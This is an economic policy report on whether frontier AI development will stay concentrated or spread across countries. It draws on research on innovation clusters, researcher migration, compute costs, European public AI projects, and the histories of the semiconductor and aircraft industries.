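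The collapse of Kodak, which made photographic film, provided another test. In 1996 Kodak employed about half of the inventors in Rochester, New York. Digital photography then destroyed the demand for film, and by 2007 Rochester's cluster had shrunk by about half relative to those in other cities. Moretti found that the output of Rochester inventors who worked neither at Kodak nor on photography fell by about a fifth relative to that of inventors elsewhere, more than four times the loss that the elasticity of 0.066 would predict. Either Rochester's decline also hurt its inventors in other ways, or losing a cluster does more damage than never having had one.

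Moretti then calculated what would happen if every American city had the same number of inventors in each field. Computer scientists in the Bay Area would become 23% less productive, and those in Memphis 23% more. Since most inventors work in clusters that would shrink, the country would produce about 11% fewer patents.

The elasticity is more useful than the 11% for thinking about countries. If it holds across borders, inventors in a cluster a tenth the size of the leader's would each produce about 14% fewer patents. A determined government could make up for that with money or extra researchers. The handicap may be larger, because Moretti's data leave out the years in which an inventor filed nothing, and because a developer that is slightly slower than its rivals may never have the best model. However, all of his clusters are in one country. Inventors there gather in a few cities, but such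 cities could be in several countries if researchers tend to stay where they trained.

### Distance and AI jobs

Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024), in *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied how AI knowledge spreads across 722 local labour markets in the United States, excluding Alaska and Hawaii. They identified hotspots, the places that had produced the most AI papers and patents by the end of 2006, and used about 200 million online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to see where demand for AI skills grew.

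In places 200 km farther from the nearest hotspot, the share of vacancies that listed AI skills grew about 17% less. For software developers, the difference was 27%. Distance from a hotspot of papers mattered two to four times as much as distance from a hotspot of patents, which suggests that AI jobs developed near scientific research more than near patented inventions.

Hunt and colleagues found that travel time and time zones made no difference once they took distance into account, so the difficulty of meeting or calling people is probably not the cause. State borders accounted for 20% of the effect. One possible reason is that Americans are about three times as likely to move to a county in their own state as to an equally distant one in another state, but the study's coarse migration data did not confirm this explanation. If a state border, which anyone may cross, slows the spread of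 AI jobs, a national border with visa requirements probably slows it more. The study covers AI hiring in general, much of it by companies that apply AI to their own business, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier developers.

### Where AI researchers go

Studies usually track top AI researchers by looking at who publishes at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a sample of 675 authors from 2019, 59% were at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, repeats the count for 2025. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of top researchers working in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, and the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

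These figures show more of a shift between the United States and China than a spread to other countries. Together, the two had 73.5% of top researchers in 2022 and 74.8% in 2025. Their combined contribution to the concentration index barely changed, going from about 2,890 points to 2,820. The Carnegie Endowment finds that other Asian countries are gaining ground and that Europe is losing it.

China's share has grown because it trains more researchers and keeps more of them. The Carnegie study tracked 10,280 researchers and found that nearly 60% earned their first degrees in China, compared with 13% in the United States, according to the Phoenix AI Research Institute (凤凰AI研究院), part of a Chinese news company. Of those with Chinese first degrees, 69% now work in China, up from 57% in 2022.

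Few of the researchers already in America have left. Of the 100 Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and only ten had moved to Chinese ones. Those ten included some influential people, such as Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. The main change seems to be that fewer researchers are coming to America.

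Similarly, Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone. The chart behind these figures shows arrivals minus departures, so more departures may explain part of the fall. The net figure was still positive in 2025, at 26 on a 12-month average, down from a peak of about 325 in 2022. Because the dataset leaves out researchers in China, it may miss much of the movement between the two leading countries. India had the largest net loss in 2025, at about 17, and Canada lost about 7.

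Visa policy is one likely cause. Sheehan and Zhuang describe restrictions on Chinese students since 2018, long delays in renewing visas, and prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. They also point out that China now has many places to work at the forefront of AI, but had few ten years ago, so easier American visas might not bring back the earlier flow. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, but attracts few foreigners. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had gone the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

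China may not need many foreign researchers. The Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers credited on seven papers by DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, and found that more than half had never had an affiliation outside China. This shows that a country with enough good universities and companies can build a near-frontier developer mostly from people who never left. Most of the DeepSeek researchers who had trained in the United States had gone home, but this is little evidence that Chinese students in general do so, because those who stayed in America would rarely appear on a DeepSeek paper.

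The model with immobile workers is therefore becoming the better description of the United States and China, and two clusters can exist in that model. Smaller countries are in a weaker position because they train fewer people and because a researcher from Toronto or Bangalore faces less suspicion in San Francisco than one from Beijing.

### Research by AI systems

If AI systems take over much of AI research, they could weaken clusters. A developer that needs fewer specialists has less use for a shared pool of them. AI could also spread published knowledge more evenly. Moretti found that inventors who moved to larger clusters began to cite more patents, especially local ones, even though anyone can read a patent. A system that searches every paper and patent would give an inventor in a remote town much of that benefit, but it could not supply what laboratories keep secret.

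Automated research could also make clusters stronger, by tying research to compute. A country can only run as many AI researchers as its chips allow. For a rough illustration, suppose that a country's research output depends on its share of the world's top researchers, *P*, and its share of compute, *K*:

$$\text{output} \propto P^{1-c}K^{c}$$

Here *c* is the weight of compute, which would rise as AI systems did more of the work. The United States has 34% of top researchers by the Carnegie measure and 72% of compute by Epoch AI's, and China has 41% and 10%. If only people mattered (*c* = 0), American output would be 0.84 times China's, but it would overtake China's once *c* passed about 0.08. It would be about 2.5 times China's at *c* = 0.5 and 4.2 times at *c* = 0.75. The exact ratios are unreliable, because conference authors are an imperfect proxy for frontier researchers and most compute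 is used for other work. But the gap in compute is so much wider than the gap in people that even partial automation would favour the United States.

The studies of clusters can't show which effect is larger, because Moretti's data end in 2007 and Hunt and colleagues' data end in 2019, before AI systems could do much research. Developers can also rent compute abroad, so a chip shortage at home matters less as long as foreign data centers will serve them. As research comes to depend more on compute and less on people, a government that wants to keep a rival's cluster small will gain less by refusing visas and more by restricting access to chips and data centers.

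## The view that the frontier will spread to more countries

People who expect frontier AI to spread think newcomers can copy the leaders cheaply, which would make a large home market and an established cluster matter less. The cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Methods leak out of the leading laboratories, and followers can train on the leaders' outputs or start from models that others give away. Governments that fear depending on a foreign supplier may also pay for a domestic developer that no private investor would back.

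### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Using a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. It also cites a 2025 analysis in which the price of reaching a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, and about 40-fold in the middle of the range. A country that is satisfied with the capabilities of two years ago can therefore get them for very little money.

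But as Gomes points out, these are prices for running finished models. The cost of training has not fallen nearly as much, and the frontier keeps advancing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. A dollar spent on chips buys about 30% more computing power each year, so most of that growth came from higher spending.

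Suppose a leader quadruples its compute every year and has *R* times as much as a follower. The follower then has as much compute as the leader had this many years ago:

$$\text{compute lag} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln 4}$$

A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute is one year behind, and one with a sixteenth is two years behind. To keep the gap from growing, a follower must quadruple its compute every year, as the leader does. If it spends the same amount on renting chips each year, it falls about 0.8 years further behind every year.

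The lag in capability may be shorter than the lag in compute, because the follower can use methods that nobody knew when the leader had the same number of chips. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which puts China 1.4 years behind according to the formula, but Dan Wang estimates that Chinese developers are six to nine months behind American ones. National totals are only a rough measure of the compute individual developers use, but the difference suggests that followers can make up a good part of their disadvantage in other ways.

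The leaders also can't keep quadrupling their compute every year for much longer, which may be a better argument for spread than falling prices. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry, and a follower with a rising budget could start to close the gap. However, everyone else would have to share the remaining fifth of the world's compute.

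### Leaks, distillation and open weights

Newcomers can skip some of the research by hiring people who already know what works. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on how countries other than the two superpowers could reach the frontier, Leicht (2026) calls this "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". He expects it to work less well over time, because laboratories are dividing their staff into closed groups and AI systems are taking over work that used to require people to share information.

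In distillation, which doesn't require anyone to move, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the work of writing good examples and testing which kinds help. The copy tends to be weakest on tasks that the questions didn't cover. If a developer keeps its best model for internal use or for a few approved customers, followers can't query it and so can't distill it.

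An open-weight model helps a follower more, because the follower can download the finished model and continue training it. Gomes notes that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free software can run compressed versions on an ordinary computer. This matters most in countries with few AI chips. Gomes cites a 2024 count showing that cloud companies offered the necessary chips in only 30 countries.

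No foreign government can take back a model that people have already downloaded, but the developer may stop publishing new versions. Gomes adds that running someone else's model does not give a country the ability to train its own. Open weights therefore spread the use of AI much more widely than the ability to build frontier models.

### Training at several sites

A country with enough money to train a frontier model may still lack enough electricity at any one site. It could get around this by training the model at several sites at once. Each site trains a complete copy of the model on different data. The sites then exchange the changes to their copies, average those changes, and continue training from the result.

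How well this works depends on how often the sites have to exchange data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes. A full set of changes is then two terabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link that carries a terabit per second. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, their chips are idle more than half the time. If they exchange changes every hundred steps instead, the chips are idle less than 2% of the time. But the sites' copies of the model grow more different between exchanges, so waiting too long can make the combined model worse.

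Training split across sites would suit a group of countries. Leicht suggests using renewable power in Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal, and nuclear power in France and Finland. He also thinks spreading the work would make the project less dependent on any one government.

But it doesn't reduce the number of chips the project needs. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the European Union wants companies to build seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centers with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. Seven centers of that minimum size could use the equivalent of 700,000 chips on one model if they lost no time working together. Leicht estimates that a frontier project needs about three million.

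### The price of entry

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's compute spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Both companies use much of this compute to serve customers. A new public laboratory would have few customers at first, so it could spend a larger share of its budget on research.

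Some Chinese developers have reported training runs that cost only a few million dollars. Leicht considers these figures misleading because the final run is a small part of the total cost. A developer also needs compute for experiments, the later stages of training, and the AI agents that write much of its code. He estimates that a group of democracies would have to spend about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier.

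| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Three million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, installed in data centers | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to households, industries and regions to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting compute until the data centers open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
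| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht says his figures for chips and data centers could be off by a lot but should be the right order of magnitude. Part of his staff estimate looks high. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, who would cost $3–5 billion over four years at the $5–8 million a year he would pay each of them. Correcting this would change the total little, since chips and data centers make up more than half of it.

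Matching one leading laboratory in 2026 would cost roughly $66 billion, which is OpenAI's compute bill plus his figure of about $16 billion a year for staff. The cost is also rising. In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded in June, Leicht estimated that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion, which would bring the four-year total to about $600 billion by December.

Money may not be enough to get the chips. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* finds little customer lock-in to any one AI model, but a great deal further down the supply chain. Nvidia and the big cloud companies hold multi-year contracts for manufacturing and memory that a newcomer couldn't match in a reasonable time, and suppliers ration their output instead of selling it to the highest bidder. The American government could also block the project from buying chips or using American coding agents.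 Leicht would respond by threatening to withhold European chipmaking machines and materials, though he calls this a highly risky bet.

### What governments have committed

Control over AI has become "a widely shared priority" among governments, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, but they still spend far less than frontier development costs. The EU is offering €10 billion ($11.4 billion) for its seven gigafactories and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors, McNeil reports. At a leading laboratory's spending rate of $66 billion a year, the public money would last about two months and the full €30 billion about six. The money would also pay for data centers shared by many users rather than for one developer.

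The EU plans a larger fund, of €50 billion, for technology companies, which would rely on private money. But Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, observes that the EU tends to miss its targets when it relies on private money and to meet them when it buys something itself or guarantees a market.

Individual countries have pledged less. India approved a programme of about $1.25 billion over five years in March 2024, Canada set aside C$2 billion for AI compute the same year, and Britain gave its AI plan £2 billion in 2025. Each sum would fund a leading laboratory for one to two weeks. Japan's 2024 plan for more than ¥10 trillion of support by 2030, about $65 billion, is much larger, but it covers semiconductors as well as AI. Canada has since moved further towards building its own capacity, and its prime minister made a new announcement on the subject in October 2026,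 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026).

Private investment does not fill the gap. *AI's Economic Winners* (Patterson, 2026) cites estimates of $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain for 2024. The American figure rose to about $286 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

### National and joint projects in late 2026

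The French company Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. It runs one of the largest AI data centers in the EU, but McNeil reports that it hasn't kept pace with OpenAI or with Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek. In early December 2026, Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other European groups pledged to speed up AI development, with projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). Using AI well in factories and aircraft could produce such gains without a European frontier model.

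The closest thing to a joint laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, and it will combine public compute with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion. A leading American laboratory would spend that much in about six days. Work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to the Telecompaper article.

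Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), which AI agents wrote from another outlet's report, puts the laboratory's compute at 100 million chip-hours a year. If the figure is right, the laboratory would have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously, while Leicht's project would have about 260 times as many. The article describes the laboratory's aim as finding new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. EFAI is therefore better understood as a bet that Europe can find a different route to the frontier. Leicht thinks such bets belong in a broad portfolio but are unlikely to succeed, because a developer with far more compute would probably find any better method too.

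South Korea's programme is more direct. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to develop national models, with a target of 95% of the performance of the best foreign models. This is a plan to follow the frontier closely while relying on others to advance it.

Leicht's $500 billion laboratory is still a proposal, and he thinks it probably won't happen. He also thinks a cheaper version would be pointless. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their ties with the United States. The EU, Canada or Australia might still leave if the United States offered them data centers and exemptions from export controls. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises Leicht's essay but worries that people could use it to argue for doing nothing.

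### Hosting instead of building

Data centers can spread to countries that have no frontier developer. If an American company trains its models in Abu Dhabi, the United Arab Emirates gains compute, construction work and some bargaining power, but not a developer of its own.

Hosting data centers may still be a sensible choice. Forethought suggests that countries build secure data centers with frontier companies in exchange for guaranteed access to the companies' models. This would cost far less than building a laboratory, and the companies would gain some independence from their own government. Chatham House, however, warns that countries that align themselves with a superpower become junior partners, with few options if the superpower's priorities change. It adds that the UAE's investments help the United States reinforce its dominance.

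Speed matters more than most subsidies in attracting data centers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that delaying an American data center by a year would cost more than doubling its electricity price. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference. Electricity can cost two or three times as much in Europe as in America, but a government could offset at least part of that by approving sites and grid connections quickly.

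### When entry is worth its cost

Whether a country should pay to develop frontier AI depends on what it would lose by staying out. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes four possible scenarios, based on how fast the frontier advances and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
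|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If the gap is small, countries have little reason to build a frontier model, because companies can buy or download something nearly as good. Countries gain more by using AI well, as Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend in *The Race Worth Winning*. Fast progress makes good adoption more urgent but doesn't make a domestic model more useful.

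In Chokepoint World, a few developers have systems that others can't copy, and the American government restricts access to those systems. These conditions would make a domestic frontier model extremely valuable but also very hard to build. Leading developers would have learned to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, and the United States would still control the best chips. Winter-Levy advises some middle powers to look for a position in the supply chain that would make cutting them off harmful to whoever did it.

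Entry looks most promising when progress is slow and the best models are far better than cheap ones. Slow progress gives a newcomer time to catch up, and the large gap makes the best models worth having. This combination may not last, though, because slow progress also gives the makers of cheap models time to catch up. Winter-Levy notes that the speed of progress and the size of the gap are linked, since progress that depends on huge amounts of compute could be fast and also favour the leading country.

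Suppose a coalition produces $25 trillion a year and spends 0.5% of that, or $125 billion, on Leicht's project each year. If the coalition has a 20% chance of losing access to the best foreign models in any year, and the project has a 50% chance of succeeding, the project has a 10% chance of preventing a loss that year. It would then break even if having to use the next-best models cost the coalition 5% of its output. If loss of access were certain, the break-even figure would be 1%. Sales of the coalition's own models would lower both figures.

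A cheaper option is a fast follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. Leicht argues that this solves the wrong problem, because a follower would have nothing to copy if the United States withheld its best models, and importing them would be cheaper if it didn't. But countries can also lose access temporarily, as happened when the American government cut off foreign users in June 2026 and later let them back. A domestic follower would limit the damage during such an interruption, but so would a Chinese open-weight model. A follower is therefore worth paying for mainly where a country would not trust the Chinese model, such as in its armed forces or power grid.

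## What semiconductors show

Making advanced chips, like training frontier models, requires a very large upfront investment and skills that improve with practice. The chip industry is about seventy years old, long enough to show whether leadership concentrates in a few places and whether it stays there. Leadership has become highly concentrated, but it has moved between countries several times.

### From the United States to East Asia

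Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, trace the industry from the invention of the transistor at Bell Labs in New Jersey in the late 1940s. In the early 1960s American military and space programmes bought about half of the integrated circuits made in the United States. Private demand then took over, and American companies dominated through the 1970s. Bown and Wang list the ten largest chip companies by revenue at ten-year intervals, and sorting them by headquarters gives this table:

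| Headquarters | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Japan | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Europe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Japan rose in the chip industry through memory chips, which are nearly interchangeable between makers. Its government organised joint research from 1976 to 1979. Banks tied to the chipmakers kept lending in downturns, so Japanese companies could expand when American ones couldn't. By 1990, NEC and Toshiba were the world's two largest chip companies.

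American trade policy then helped other countries enter the market. In 1986 Japan agreed, under threat of tariffs, to limit its chip exports. The limits kept prices up, which made chipmaking more profitable for newcomers. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6% in 1987 to 16% in 1999, and by 2000 Samsung was the world's second-largest chip company.

The number of companies making computer memory has shrunk. Between 1974 and 1992, an average of 18 companies sold each generation of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers (Irwin and Klenow, 1994, *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*). By 2024, three companies made nearly all of it: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

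The most advanced production of logic chips, which process data, moved to Taiwan. TSMC opened there in 1987, with $100 million from the government, to manufacture chips that other companies designed. A 2021 estimate put TSMC's share of world production of chips below ten nanometres (a label for how advanced the process is) at 92%, and Samsung's at 8%. Those shares give a concentration index of about 8,530, equivalent to production split equally among 1.2 countries. Intel was still the largest chip company by revenue in 2020, but by this estimate it made none of these chips.

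The headquarters of the leading chip companies became more concentrated in the United States after 2010, but manufacturing had moved abroad. Squaring each country's percentage share of the ten places in the table and adding the results gives a concentration index of 4,600 for 1980, 2,600 for 2010 and 5,400 for 2020. The index rose after 2010 because of American companies, but four of the seven on the 2020 list (Qualcomm, Broadcom, Nvidia and Apple) design chips and leave the manufacturing to others. The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020.

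### Learning by doing

Early in the production of a new chip, as many as 90% of the units may be faulty. With practice, the share can fall below 10%. Economists call this learning by doing: the cost of each unit falls as the total made so far rises. A simple learning curve is

$$c = c_1E^{-b}, \qquad \text{learning rate} = 1-2^{-b}$$

where *c* is the cost per chip, *E* is experience and *c*₁ is the cost at one unit of experience. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls when experience doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, *b* is about 0.32. Suppose a company's cost is $10 per chip once it has made a million:

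| Chips made so far | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per chip | $10.00 | $8.00 | $6.40 | $5.12 | $4.10 |

A newcomer that has made one million chips spends 95% more per chip than a leader that has made eight million. If it matches the leader's price, it loses money on every sale until it catches up, and many companies can't afford those losses.

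The newcomer's position is better if it can learn from the leader. Irwin and Klenow measured how much companies do this, using 32 companies' quarterly sales of seven generations of DRAM. They had no data on each company's costs, so they inferred the costs from prices and market shares, assuming that when all companies sell at the same price, those with larger shares have lower costs.

The learning rate averaged 20%. A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. If each chip made by a rival counts as 0.3 of a chip, the newcomer in the example has the experience of making 3.4 million chips and the leader 8.3 million. The newcomer's costs are then 33% higher than the leader's, instead of 95% higher.

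A government that subsidises its own chipmakers therefore helps foreign ones learn too. Irwin and Klenow also found that Japanese companies learned no faster than others, so Japan's rise needs another explanation, such as cheaper and steadier credit.

Experience making one generation of DRAM memory chips helped little with the next. The effect was only marginally significant in two of the seven generations and absent in the rest. A leader's manufacturing advantage therefore mostly disappeared with each new generation, and a rival with enough money could start nearly even. This may be why leadership in memory chips could shift even though production was so concentrated.

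A lead in logic chips may be harder to overturn. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) studies chips other than memory, using 17,089 survey responses from companies that ordered them between 2004 and 2019. It estimates a learning rate of 22%, close to the DRAM figure, but also finds that experience carries over between technologies. Making one type of chip gives a manufacturer about 18% as much useful experience with a second type as making the second type would. TSMC's long practice with older chips therefore helps it make the newest ones.

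Goldberg and colleagues also find learning across borders, though a manufacturer learns about seven times more from its own output than from the same amount made abroad. This result depends on how they interpret prices. Countries that start making a type of chip later tend to charge less from the outset than the pioneers did, and they take this as a sign that the later countries learned from the pioneers. They acknowledge that early subsidies could produce the same pattern. If their model leaves out learning across borders, the estimated learning rate falls to 12%.

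Companies and governments also arranged for knowledge to cross borders. Japan's trade ministry negotiated over licences for foreign technology, South Korea's three big chipmakers formed 22 technology alliances with foreign companies in 1983–85, and Taiwan built a pilot plant with the American company RCA. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

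China spent heavily but had less access to this technology. From 2010 to 2022 it committed about $42 to chips for every $1,000 of annual GDP, compared with South Korea's $51, although the Chinese data are incomplete. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China has not reached the frontier at any step of chipmaking. One explanation they find persuasive is that China's market was too small until the 2010s to make foreign companies share technology in return for access. Since then, American export controls have made foreign technology harder to get.

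### A supply chain spread across countries

Akimitsu measures concentration at each step of making an AI chip. Most of his figures are indexes of concentration among companies, but his figure for leading-edge fabrication is one country's share of output.

| Step | Concentration | Unit | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | index by company | ASML (Netherlands) |
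| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | 8,100 | index by company | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | index by company | SK Hynix (South Korea), about 57%; Samsung; Micron |
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | index by company | three companies with 74% between them |
| Leading-edge fabrication | 92% | share of output by location | Taiwan |

The 92% figure is the oldest, from a 2021 source that predates TSMC's production in Arizona. The index for memory understates concentration by country because it counts the two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, separately. If SK Hynix has 57% of the market, an index of 4,174 implies that Samsung and Micron have about a fifth each. Combining the South Korean shares raises the index to around 6,600.

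Each step has its own fixed costs and learning curve, and skill at one is little help with another, so a company that can build lithography machines can't necessarily run a chip factory. Increasing returns leave each step with few suppliers, but those suppliers don't have to be in the same country. Chips are light and valuable, so they are cheap to ship, and a 1997 agreement removed tariffs on many high-tech goods. Stronger international rules on patents and trade secrets made it safer for designers to send their plans to foreign factories. Each step could therefore stay where a company had become good at it. Some steps benefit from being close together, though, and Bown and Wang note that chip factories and assembly plants have moved towards each other.

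No country can make a frontier AI chip alone. A chip designed in America needs Dutch machines, a Taiwanese factory and, usually, South Korean memory. The factory also needs raw materials such as gallium, and China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium.

Akimitsu argues that the danger at such chokepoints is losing the supply, not paying more for it. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would add only 0.9% to that cost, but without gallium the manufacturer couldn't make the chip. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Some proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements start with chips because chipmaking has so few suppliers.

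### What subsidies had moved by 2026

Governments have tried to bring some of this production home. In 2022 the United States set aside $39 billion for chip factories, when a leading-edge factory cost more than $20 billion. The US chip industry's trade association had estimated that running a factory cost 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and attributed 40–70% of the gap to foreign subsidies. The association's members stood to gain from American subsidies, so its estimate may be high.

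The largest result is TSMC's site in Arizona. TSMC announced it in 2020, and the first factory began commercial production in the last quarter of 2024 (Focus Taiwan). Its output includes 100 million chips in a year for Apple (AppleInsider, *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year*, 2026). The second factory should reach volume production in the second half of 2027. The third is due to receive its equipment in September 2027, and site work has begun for the fourth (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). TSMC broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

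On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), executives added $100 billion to the plan, bringing the total to $265 billion. That is nearly seven times the whole American subsidy programme for factories, so grants alone can't explain it. The executives cited demand from American customers and support from federal, state and city governments.

TSMC's Arizona subsidiary made a profit of NT$17.3 billion (about $540 million) in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, or roughly 2% of TSMC's total profit. TSMC expects its new overseas factories to lower its gross margin, which was 67.7% that quarter, by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. Three points of that quarter's revenue would be about $1.2 billion.

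Taiwan is still ahead, though. TSMC began volume production of two-nanometre chips there in late 2025, while its second Arizona factory will start two years later with the older three-nanometre process. It is also building 13 advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan. Meanwhile, American dependence on the island has grown. Taiwan's exports of AI-related hardware to the United States rose nearly sevenfold between early 2022 and mid-2025, according to trade data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*.

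Japan has also attracted TSMC, whose factory there should start making three-nanometre chips in 2028. The country is trying to return to the leading edge itself through Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with government support. Rapidus set a target of mass-producing two-nanometre chips in 2027, which would put it about two years behind TSMC.

SMIC is China's largest chip manufacturer. Bown and Wang cite an OECD finding that its government support over five years exceeded 30% of its annual revenue. Hart (2026), in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*, puts SMIC's best stable process one to two generations behind TSMC. The gap may be wider, because analysts usually compare that process with TSMC's seven-nanometre one, and TSMC has since introduced five-, three- and two-nanometre processes. SMIC matters to AI because export controls stop TSMC from making leading-edge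 chips for China's largest technology companies, such as Huawei.

Subsidies have therefore achieved the most where the leading manufacturer was willing to build factories. The United States has gained factories it can regulate, but their owner is still headquartered in Taiwan.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

The history of chips suggests that frontier AI will stay concentrated in a few countries, but it is a weak guide to which countries those will be. Japan overtook the United States in memory chips within about a decade, and South Korea then overtook Japan. Whether AI leadership can shift as easily depends partly on how much experience carries over from one generation of models to the next. If little carries over, as in DRAM, a well-funded newcomer can start each generation nearly level with the leaders. Experience would carry over well if AI systems helped build their successors.

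Copying is much easier in AI than in chipmaking. Buying a chip doesn't teach a rival how to manufacture it. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the plant where they did the work, so even a chipmaker can lose knowledge when it moves production. A copied model works the same way on any suitable computer. Followers can also use distillation and open-weight models without the leader's agreement, whereas South Korea and Taiwan needed foreign partners. The lag between leaders and followers should therefore be shorter in AI than in chips.

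Chipmaking also moves more slowly than AI development. TSMC says that developing a new process and bringing it to high-volume production now takes five to seven years. AI developers release new models every few months, so the lead in models could change several times before a new chip factory opens. Whoever has the best model in 2030 will probably still depend on factories in Taiwan.

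## What large aircraft and software show

European governments paid for a second producer of large airliners, and China kept a second set of internet companies by shutting out American ones. Governments that want a frontier AI developer of their own are considering both methods. Public money worked in aircraft, but it took decades. The effect of protection in software is harder to judge because China had other advantages too.

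### Why so few companies make large aircraft

Boeing spent almost eight years and more than $15 billion developing its 787 before completing a sale, according to ITIF (2018), an American think tank on technology policy. Spread over 1,000 aircraft, that is $15 million per aircraft. If two companies each spent $15 billion and sold 500, it would be $30 million per aircraft. ITIF concludes that travellers would be worse off with more aircraft makers, because each maker would have less money for its next design.

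Few types of airliner sell in large numbers. The Boeing 747 was the best-selling wide-body (an aircraft with two aisles), yet Boeing had made only about 1,185 by 1998, 29 years after its launch. In the early 1970s Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas brought out very similar wide-bodies, the L-1011 and the DC-10. Both companies lost money, and Lockheed stopped making civil aircraft. *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988) concludes that the world market supports at most two makers of closely competing aircraft, and perhaps only one without government help.

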